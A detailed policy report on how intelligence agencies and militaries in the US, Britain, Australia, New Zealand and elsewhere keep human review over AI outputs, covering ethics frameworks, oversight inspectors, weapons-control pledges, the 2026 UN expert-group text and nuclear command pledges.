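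In July 2026, the agencies' public website still listed both texts under their old names, on the landing page for the US Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. By 21 November, the page was titled *Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, and the principles also used the new term. The likely cause is an executive order that Trump issued in September. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on websites and in policy documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name should not change which systems the texts cover.

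By late November, the agencies had renamed the principles but not publicly withdrawn them. Their presence on the website is weak evidence that staff must still follow them, because the same page lists the framework that accompanied NSM-25, also under a new name, more than five months after the White House rescinded it. Further changes may come from an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October it was given 120 days to report, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

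### GCHQ's promise of human review

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, which is still on the agency's website, is clearer than the US framework about when a person must step in. GCHQ expects software that makes predictions about individuals to collect information and flag conclusions for an analyst, without triggering any action by itself. It calls this "augmented intelligence". The analyst should treat those conclusions as only part of the evidence. In the port case, that could mean looking for satellite images of the dock before telling the minister that officials have agreed to anything.

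GCHQ also wants people without technical training to be able to interpret a system's margins of error and levels of uncertainty. Uncertainty is harder to see in a written summary than in a score. An analyst can see that an 87% match may be wrong, but the phrase "have agreed to load" looks equally certain whether the software had ten clear recordings or one recording of a bad phone line. Somebody must also tell the minister about the uncertainty, and GCHQ's chapter on AI and trust has no rule on labelling text written by software.

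GCHQ assesses whether the intrusion into privacy is necessary and proportionate before staff train software on operational data, and again before they use the software to analyse such data. The intrusion is necessary if the work serves a lawful intelligence requirement and there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. Proportionality means balancing the intrusion against the value of the information and keeping interference to a minimum. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the British body that oversees surveillance, can audit these assessments.

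The promise of human review has limits. GCHQ says that cyber defences often have to respond almost instantly, and that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a person to confirm its decision. One reason it gives for keeping analysts in charge of judgements about people is that AI in 2021 was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions". AI has improved greatly since then, so GCHQ could relax the rule without contradicting that argument. But GCHQ also says it must be able to explain decisions that affect people's privacy or national security, and better software does not remove that duty.

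A commentary on the website about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness but criticised the paper for offering vague ethics instead of applying a concrete human-rights standard. The tests of necessity and proportionality partly answer this criticism. But GCHQ planned to put the standards its developers must meet in an internal code of practice, so outsiders can see the values but few of the rules.

### Rules for analysts in New Zealand and Australia

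New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly deal with AI. Horsley explains that an agency needs a warrant for otherwise unlawful activity, such as covert surveillance in a private place, and that the warrant authorises the intrusion, not the AI as such. If a New Zealand agency had needed a warrant for the port calls, it would have covered the interception, and internal policy would have governed the summary. The agencies have policies and guidance on record-keeping, risk assessment, training and human review. Horsley's impression is that staff at both agencies understand that a person needs to verify what the software produces.

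ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, reviewed its public statement on AI in February 2026. Its principles call for "an appropriate level of human involvement" and hold people accountable for decisions. The word "appropriate" gives ASIO much more discretion than GCHQ allowed itself on predictions about individuals.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Signals Directorate* (2023) promises that human judgement will stay at the centre of the directorate's decisions. The Australian Department of Defence left the paper in place in its March 2026 policy. The directorate also wants its customers to be able to make informed decisions based on AI outputs. A minister who receives an intercept summary is a customer, so under this principle the minister has to understand what the software contributed, even if an analyst has approved the summary.

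Jessup (2024), then Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, found in *Preliminary Inquiry* that some of the country's six intelligence agencies had set up AI ethics frameworks and boards to apply them. Jessup recommended that all six keep making their AI systems more transparent and easier to audit.

The table applies the texts to the port summary.

| Check | United States | Britain (GCHQ) | New Zealand | Australia |
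|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the judgement? | An accountable person whom the agency identifies | The analyst makes the overall judgement | A person verifies the output | People are accountable for decisions |
| What goes on record? | The model version, its data, tests and outputs | A plan for each system's whole life, and privacy assessments | Details that internal policies specify | The inspector wants systems that are easier to audit |
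| How does uncertainty reach the reader? | AI text carries a mark, and staff can explain how they know | Non-specialists can interpret margins of error | Staff consider accuracy and reliability | Customers know enough to decide |
| When must a person review? | At points that depend on the risk | Before any action on a prediction about a person | Before anyone relies on the output | When the agency considers it appropriate |

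To find the missing condition, somebody has to compare the summary with the original call. At five minutes a call, checking all 60 selections would take five hours, which is feasible before a decision to stop a ship. Checking the rejected calls would take more than ten working weeks. The analyst could instead read a random sample of 100 rejected calls, but the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the five calls that the software missed. Agencies can estimate recall more reliably by testing the software beforehand on calls that people have already sorted, as long as those calls resemble the new ones.

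### Inspection by people cleared to see secrets

A published principle doesn't show whether the analyst opened the recording. To check this, an inspector with a security clearance can ask for the file and compare it with what the minister read. FIORC, a council of oversight bodies from five allied countries, includes the Australian and New Zealand inspectors-general, two Canadian bodies, the UK's IPCO and the inspector general of the US intelligence community. In some countries, parliamentary committees also examine secret evidence.

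New Zealand has the most recent published findings. Horsley was "reassured" that neither agency had enabled AI to make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. The agencies used AI to speed up work such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts. AI could still have a large influence, because software that picks 60 calls out of 5,000 determines what the analyst reads.

Horsley also found weaknesses that no outsider could have discovered. Guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and some of their paperwork did not describe the risks well enough. The agencies were filling some of the gaps and had set up an expert group to develop a risk framework and a central list of AI systems. An inspector investigating the port summary would need such a list to find out which tool had produced it.

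Jessup's Australian inquiry reached a similar conclusion in May 2024. It found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, and no AI making decisions or acting autonomously, although a small number of agencies wanted to explore systems with more autonomy. Jessup warned about automation bias and about prejudice in training data, which may be harder to detect and correct than a person's prejudice. This evidence is weaker than Horsley's because it is two years older and rests on written questions to the agencies and follow-up discussions. The published report describes no test of a system.

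Jessup also worried that AI rules written for public services could be too strict for intelligence work, and recommended that agencies keep talking to policymakers so that future laws do not rule out their activities.

Secrecy restricts what inspectors can tell the public. IGIS, the Australian inspector-general's office, usually publishes only unclassified summaries of its work, and the AI inquiry was one of the exceptions. Parliament faces the same problem. Australia's intelligence committee made AI a focus of a review it began in September 2023, but most of the submissions were classified, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Committee Activities During the Review Period*. When the committee reported 17 months later, it said it was satisfied with how the agencies managed their work and money (PJCIS, 2025). That finding covers administration in the 2022–23 financial year and gives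 little indication of whether analysts check AI summaries today.

Overseers also need enough skill and staff to keep up. Jessup found that some Australian agencies already used AI to monitor and audit other AI, while IGIS (2026) reports that the inspector-general's office does not yet use AI in its oversight work. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes a small panel of academics, former spies and technical experts that advises the commissioner of Britain's IPCO on surveillance technology. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has complained for years about its resources and remit, and ISC (2025) welcomed only the "first signs of action".

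Horsley has begun discussing with the New Zealand agencies how they will give the inspector's office continued access to their AI work, and considers it critical to build in that access while adoption is still early. For the port summary, an agency could set up its software to store each sentence with the calls it is based on. Even years later, an inspector could then find the missing condition in minutes.

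## What the pledges on human control require

The best-known American, British, Japanese and Chinese pledges all call for people to play some part in the use of force, but none sets a minimum time for review. An inspector may be able to tell from the file on a strike how long an analyst spent on it and what the analyst looked at, but whether that was enough depends on what the government had promised.

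### Four questions about a pledge

A pledge on human control can specify who has to act, at which point in the targeting chain, with what information and time, and with what power to refuse. Admiral Cooper's promise of March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" specifies the point in the chain and little else. The human could be the commander in the farming district or a junior operator with a long queue of lorries. Cooper would have kept the promise even if that person saw only a map reference, or had to justify refusals in writing but not approvals.

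The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is mainly a design requirement, and a weapon can meet it by giving people the chance to use their judgement, whether or not they do. A separate provision requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law.

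The directive partly addresses the question about information. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input from an operator. But under the directive, a commander could exercise human judgement well before the shot, by choosing an area and a type of target and then launching a weapon that finds its targets an hour later. Most weapons of that kind need senior officials' approval first.

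Britain wants "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "judgement", because a technician who loads a library of vehicle shapes into a weapon is involved in all its later strikes without judging any of them.

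In its basic policy of 2024, Japan stated that human involvement "must be ensured", whereas in its vision of November 2026 it stated that humans "bear ultimate command and responsibility". "Command" implies somebody with authority, which rules out a technician, but "responsibility" can fall on a commander who had no time to examine the strike. The new text is stronger on who answers for a decision than on what that person must do before making it. Japan makes up for this in part by wanting commanders to see, as far as possible, the assumptions behind an AI proposal and how certain it is.

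China's position paper of December 2021 calls for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. This addresses the power to refuse more clearly than Britain does, but people also need enough information to know when to halt a weapon. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons it wanted to prohibit, and one of their features was that nobody could terminate them once they had started. A weapon that its operator could stop would not fit that description, even if the operator had too little information to know when to stop it.

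Many states and campaigners prefer *meaningful human control*, a standard under which a person understands and can direct each use of force. The term has no agreed definition either. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, treats users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key component. An operator would need to know what the weapon is likely to attack and when it is likely to fail, but wouldn't have to read the code.

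In September 2025, Pakistan offered the UN talks a useful distinction between judgement and control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. An analyst who doubts that the lorry is a launcher but cannot halt the strike has judgement without control, while a commander who can halt it but has never seen the video has little basis for judgement.

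| Wording | Which person? | At which point? | What information and time? | What power to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators | Depends on the weapon and its use | Understandable controls and system status; no minimum time | Can switch functions off |
| UK: "context-appropriate human involvement" | Unspecified | During use, or earlier when setting limits | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |
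| Japan (2024): involvement "must be ensured" | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Japan (2026): "ultimate command and responsibility" | People in command | At the level of command | Assumptions, certainty and limits, as far as possible; no minimum time | Implied by command |
| China: human control | Unspecified | While the weapon operates | Unspecified | Can halt the weapon at any time |
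| Meaningful human control | The people who use the weapon | Each use of force | Enough to understand the system and the attack | Can stop or redirect the attack |

### Eighty recommendations or eight hundred

For one reviewer on an eight-hour shift in the farming district, 80 recommendations leave six minutes for each, and 800 leave 36 seconds.

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes: two to watch the drone video, two to look for a second report and one to find out how old the map of nearby houses is. With 80 recommendations, the reviewer can do this for each one and still have a minute to decide. With 800, the reviewer can perhaps read the software's summary and glance at a still image. Proper checks on all 800 would take almost 67 hours, so the army would need nine reviewers instead of one.

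Rushed reviews also let more errors through. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors when given six minutes per recommendation but only a quarter when given 36 seconds. With the longer review, one of the four errors in 80 recommendations gets through, compared with 30 of the 40 errors in 800 recommendations with the shorter one. The army then attacks 30 times as many wrong targets, although the software has produced only ten times as many recommendations. The catch rates are invented, but some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when reviewers don't have time to complete the check.

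The next table applies each wording to this process, ignoring for the moment whether it legally covers software that only recommends.

| Wording | Six minutes each | 36 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Satisfied | Satisfied, if officials consider that level appropriate |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Satisfied | Satisfied, since a person takes part |
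| Involvement "must be ensured" | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| "Ultimate command and responsibility" | Satisfied | Satisfied, since the commander still answers for the strike |
| Human control, with power to halt | Satisfied | Satisfied, if the reviewer can reject a target |
| Meaningful human control | Satisfied, if the reviewer uses the time to understand the case | Probably not satisfied |

Only meaningful human control clearly separates the two cases, and even its supporters have not agreed on how many seconds of review are too few. Japan wants commanders to see an AI system's assumptions, but the software can display them on every screen without leaving the reviewer time to read them.

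In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that early reports of 20-second reviews by users of Israel's Lavender system were probably wrong. Drawing on later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they argue that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the most important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold. That decision corresponds to step 2 of the targeting chain, so a pledge about the final decision would not cover it.

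### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes, among other things, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and systems "that are not weapon systems". The program that ranks a lorry third of 40 falls under that last exclusion because it contains no explosive and fires nothing.

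The directive may still cover the bomb that destroys the lorry. It allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it does not regulate how the operator selects them. A person who accepts 800 recommendations in a shift has, formally, selected 800 targets. The directive's rules on testing, understandable controls and auditable data would apply to the same ranking function if an engineer built it into the weapon.

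The law of war and the rules of engagement apply however the army builds the system, and the Pentagon's five principles of 2020 cover AI in general. The directive's scope matters because the directive turns general values into duties for particular officials. An American officer who wants to know how much testing a recommendation tool needs will not find the answer in the directive.

The directive's wording dates from January 2023 and may already be out of date. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive in his memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, and told it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether a revised version is in force.

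Two proposals appeared while the update was pending. In one, *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and commands drones can itself be an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Otherwise, it argues, the Pentagon's safeguards would cover the drone but not the program that decides where the drone goes.

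This would cover a program that sends drones to attack by itself, but not the software in the farming district, which still needs the commander. CSIS also writes that its definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That much broader test might include a recommendation tool, but the proposed definition would not, because it still requires that no person intervene. CSIS is also trying to solve a different problem. It believes Russia and Ukraine are ahead in autonomous systems, so it wants the United States to field them faster and to expand testing as it does.

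*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on the law and policy website Just Security, proposes smaller changes. It recommends that the Pentagon explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be. One of the Pentagon's examples is a particular formation of enemy tanks. In the article's hypothetical case, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a person selected those targets, and unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

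Just Security also asks how the Pentagon would classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to a commander, but does not propose a rule for them. This question is closer to the gap in scope, since such agents shape a strike long before anyone fires. To cover the lorry software, the Pentagon would need a test based on how much a program influences the choice of target, even when a person makes that choice. Officials would then have to decide how much influence is enough, because an ordinary road map also affects what a commander attacks.

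### How West Point cadets handled bad advice

All the pledges assume that a person can notice when the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment. For comparison, they used 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university.

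Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also said whether this adviser had gone through extensive testing or was still undergoing it. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

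The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

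Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, while civilians changed theirs about as often in both cases. A principle that requires ministries to test AI could therefore improve human review as well as the software, provided that the reviewers learn the results.

The researchers reported that both groups often rejected correct AI advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds between them and received AI advice in about 44% of those, or roughly 520 rounds. The analysis covers almost the same number, 516, so the totals seem to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who kept it.

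The study gives some reason to think that future officers can resist bad advice, but it cannot show that West Point's training is the cause. Cadets were much better at the task from the start. During practice they got 77% correct, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people act on a wrong recommendation, not whether they notice a target that the software has missed.

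The survey also differed from a shift in the farming district because it took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure what happens after several hours. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate. A reviewer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row may be less alert than a cadet in the third round of a test.

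The cadets had the advantage of recording their own answer before they saw the advice, and an army could copy this procedure. A reviewer whose screen already shows "launcher, 87%" has no independent first impression to compare with the system's answer. None of the pledges requires an army to ask for the human answer first.

### Flexible or fixed wording

In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgement depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. This is the main argument for flexible wording, and it is a good one. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, so they could not defend the ship under a rule that required them to spend six minutes on each target. A minimum time short enough for missile defence would be too short to protect people in a town.

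More human intervention does not always mean fewer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress. A strict rule on human control would have to avoid encouraging people to overrule a machine merely to show that they are in charge.

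Flexible wording also makes breaches very hard to prove. The officials who choose the level of judgement usually decide whether it was appropriate. Two members of a coalition could promise "appropriate" human judgement, one allowing six minutes for it and the other 36 seconds, and both could claim to have kept their word. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. In a United Nations transcript from the talks on autonomous weapons, another delegation argued that states need the concept of human control to establish who is legally responsible when an attack violates the law.

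The need for flexibility is a reason not to impose one review time on every weapon, but a ministry can still set one for each system. The army in the farming district could require six minutes and a look at the video before a strike on a parked lorry, and allow five seconds for an incoming rocket. An inspector could check whether the army followed both rules, and the general standard could remain as flexible as the Pentagon wants.

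### The UN text of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a UN group of governmental experts tried to agree on common wording for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its task was to draft elements of the agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, and had to decide by consensus.

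Much of the disagreement was about when a person has to be in control. At one consultation, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control earlier and less directly (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), included the sentence "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", which allows either answer.

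In the last week of talks, delegations argued over the word order of "human judgement and control", the phrase used in the June 2026 draft. The final report, which the group adopted on 4 September, refers to "control and human judgement". 한겨레21 attributes the change to the United States and other states. Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the earlier order because "control" on its own might not require control by a person. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to put "human" before both nouns.

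The group also dropped several safeguards that bear directly on the four questions. 한겨레21 compared the two versions.

| June 2026 draft | Final report, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a weapon works | These terms are gone; people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects |
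| No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | Deleted |
| No significant change to targets or mission limits during use unless a person makes or approves it | Deleted |
| Limits on how many engagements a weapon carries out by itself | Deleted |
| No production, purchase or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Deleted |

The limit on engagements was the part of the draft that came closest to addressing the amount of human review, since it would have restricted how much a machine may do after one human decision. The rule on changing targets addressed when in the chain a person must be involved, because it would have required a person to intervene again whenever the mission changed.

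States gave legal and practical reasons for the cuts. Russia, India and Israel said the meaning of terms such as "traceability" was unclear. Türkiye argued that nobody can make a learning system perfectly predictable, and Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for perfection. Israel also objected to the clause on the effects of attacks, holding that humanitarian law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the available information, not advance knowledge of everything the weapon will do. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria was puzzled because the clause had long been in the draft and no delegation had objected to it before.

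In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair explains that he removed the paragraph banning production and transfer because of a problem with its verb. "Shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He left the issue for possible future negotiations.

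The surviving text still requires control and human judgement so that states comply with the law. It also describes how people exercise them and includes measures on risk and accountability. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But governments started to limit its meaning before they adopted it. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase on control and human judgement sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important, but that each state should choose its form.

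The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon may matter more for decision support than its wording on control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, explains that the definition covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase means much the same. The post questions this and suggests that sensors and analytical software in a network could now count as parts of a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I might then require states to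 review whether those sensors and software are lawful.

The definition depends on what a system *can* do, so a missile battery with an automatic mode could fall within it even if the crew always uses manual mode. The lorry software would fall outside it as long as it can only send recommendations to people, but if an engineer connected it to the battery, the combined system could fall within the definition.

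The chair also addressed a problem similar to Just Security's scattered tanks. A "specific group of targets" means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified. If they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the system counts as autonomous. By this reading, drones that search for any tank in the area are autonomous, while drones that can still recognise the original vehicles are harder to classify.

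Supporters of a new treaty hoped to build on this text. The ICRC (2026) had asked states in August not to weaken the draft's definition or prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report does not reflect all the progress states had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria wanted the existing treaty's review conference in November to order those negotiations, and warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

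Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the parties at the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. On 20 November, the conference told the expert group to continue drafting rules until 2028 and to recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

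## Functions states say they will not automate

A reserved function is a task that a state says it will not hand to AI, or will not hand to AI unless a person makes the decision. States have published such promises about the use of nuclear weapons, the decision to kill, and intelligence work that affects people's rights. Most of the nuclear promises still stand. The US government issued the most detailed list of reserved functions for intelligence work in October 2024, and it lasted 19 months.

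### The nuclear pledges

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest nuclear pledge in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They repeated it at the UN in October 2025. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made on behalf of all three, promises "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and names no exceptions.

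Britain also made its own pledge in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. The Ministry of Defence promised that, however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" indicates that the prime minister must be in charge, rather than a general or a technician, whereas the joint pledge does not make clear who must be. But a prime minister could keep political control while software did all the work of detecting an attack.

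Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Five weeks later, the US Congress included in its annual defence act a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must take a positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As a statute, this has the highest legal rank of any text in the table below, but it only states policy and sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have gone further by cutting off money for any nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

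| Text | Date | What people must control | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and American pledge | 2022 | All critical actions that inform or execute a decision on use | Political | The three repeated it in October 2025 |
| British defence AI strategy | June 2022 | The weapons, at the political level | Policy | No known withdrawal |
| NSM-25 framework (US) | October 2024 | Critical actions that inform or execute a president's decision to start or end use | Presidential policy | Rescinded in June 2026 |
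| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political | No known withdrawal; the UN General Assembly took note of it in December 2025 |
| US defence act | December 2024 | The execution of a president's decision | Statute, without a penalty | A president cannot rescind it |

The US State Department included nearly the same broad wording in the first version of its political declaration on military AI, released in February 2023. It dropped the clause from the November 2023 version, so states that endorsed that version did not commit to anything on nuclear weapons by doing so. The declaration from the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul restored the clause with small changes, but China did not support the declaration.

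### From warning to launch

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes in the middle of a longer process. Satellites and radars pick up signs of an attack, and staff judge whether the signs are real. Advisers present options, and the leader decides. Officers then authenticate the order and send it to crews, who launch the missiles.

Under a pledge that covers only the decision, a state could automate everything before and after it. Software could classify a warning as an attack, recommend a response and, once the leader agreed, launch the missiles without a crew. The French, British and American wording also requires people to take part in judging the warning and carrying out the order, if those actions count as "critical".

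The case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, shows why the warning stage matters. Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had found, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep a promise not to automate the launch decision.

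Even very accurate warning software would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. A program that checks the sky once a minute, never misses a real attack and wrongly reports one only once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. A leader who has full control of the decision but sees only the words "attack under way" may have a few minutes to work out that the alarm is probably false.

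The narrow wording has some advantages, since China accepted it and it is fairly easy to say what would violate it. The scope of the broad wording depends on what each government considers critical. A defence ministry could classify a program that filters radar signals as a minor aid, even if the officers at the next stage never see what it filtered out. Neither version sets a minimum time for review or requires the leader to see the raw data. "Involvement" is also a weak word, as it is in Britain's policy on autonomous weapons, because an officer who forwards every warning counts as involved.

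### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, was its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Member states took note of both the US–Chinese statement and the French and British version of the broad pledge. They were worried that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond.

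The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of these systems, but it is not binding. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put human control into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use on their own. States could then voluntarily tell other governments how they do this, where national security allows.

The Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the Indian think tank ORF. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, did not vote against it.

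Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, had already made a promise very close to what the Assembly wanted. They repeated it in the same paragraph in which they explained that they had not supported the resolution in committee because it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They have a point, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as verifying that a state has given up its weapons. It does not mention that AI might help a government recognise false alarms.

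ORF suspects the nuclear powers had another motive, which was to avoid commitments that might later constrain their strategy. The resolution does ask for more than the pledge, because it calls for a published doctrine, which would let outsiders compare a state's procedures with its promise. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American vote with President Trump's wish to win a "race" for dominance in AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain and France voted the same way. The sharpest American criticism that Klare quotes, a warning about "a global governance regime", concerned a different resolution, on military AI in general.

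A year later, states without nuclear weapons tried again. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended its first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. The treaty is separate from the NPT, and France, Britain and the United States said in October 2025 that it does not change their legal obligations, so the conference's appeal puts only political pressure on them.

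### Refusals to delegate killing

In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions". Several governments say something similar, but they usually rule out much less.

France's position dates from April 2019, when Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said the country refused to entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee spelled out this position, rejecting weapons that can both change their own rules of operation, particularly those on attacking targets, and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set their operating limits and certain other conditions were met.

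Britain has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. For years this promised little, because British doctrine defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time. The 2022 policy is stronger because it rejects autonomous weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but it declined.

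In 2018, Germany's governing parties rejected autonomous weapons that are beyond human control. The next coalition agreement, in 2021, rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are *completely* beyond human control. Adding "completely" narrows the refusal, because a little human control may be enough to exempt a weapon.

| State | What it rules out | What it can still do | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
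| France | Lethal weapons that act fully autonomously and escape all human control | Use autonomous functions within a commander's limits | Ministerial position from 2019; no known withdrawal |
| United Kingdom | Weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement | Set limits in advance and let the weapon choose targets, if the context allows | Policy; current in October 2025 |
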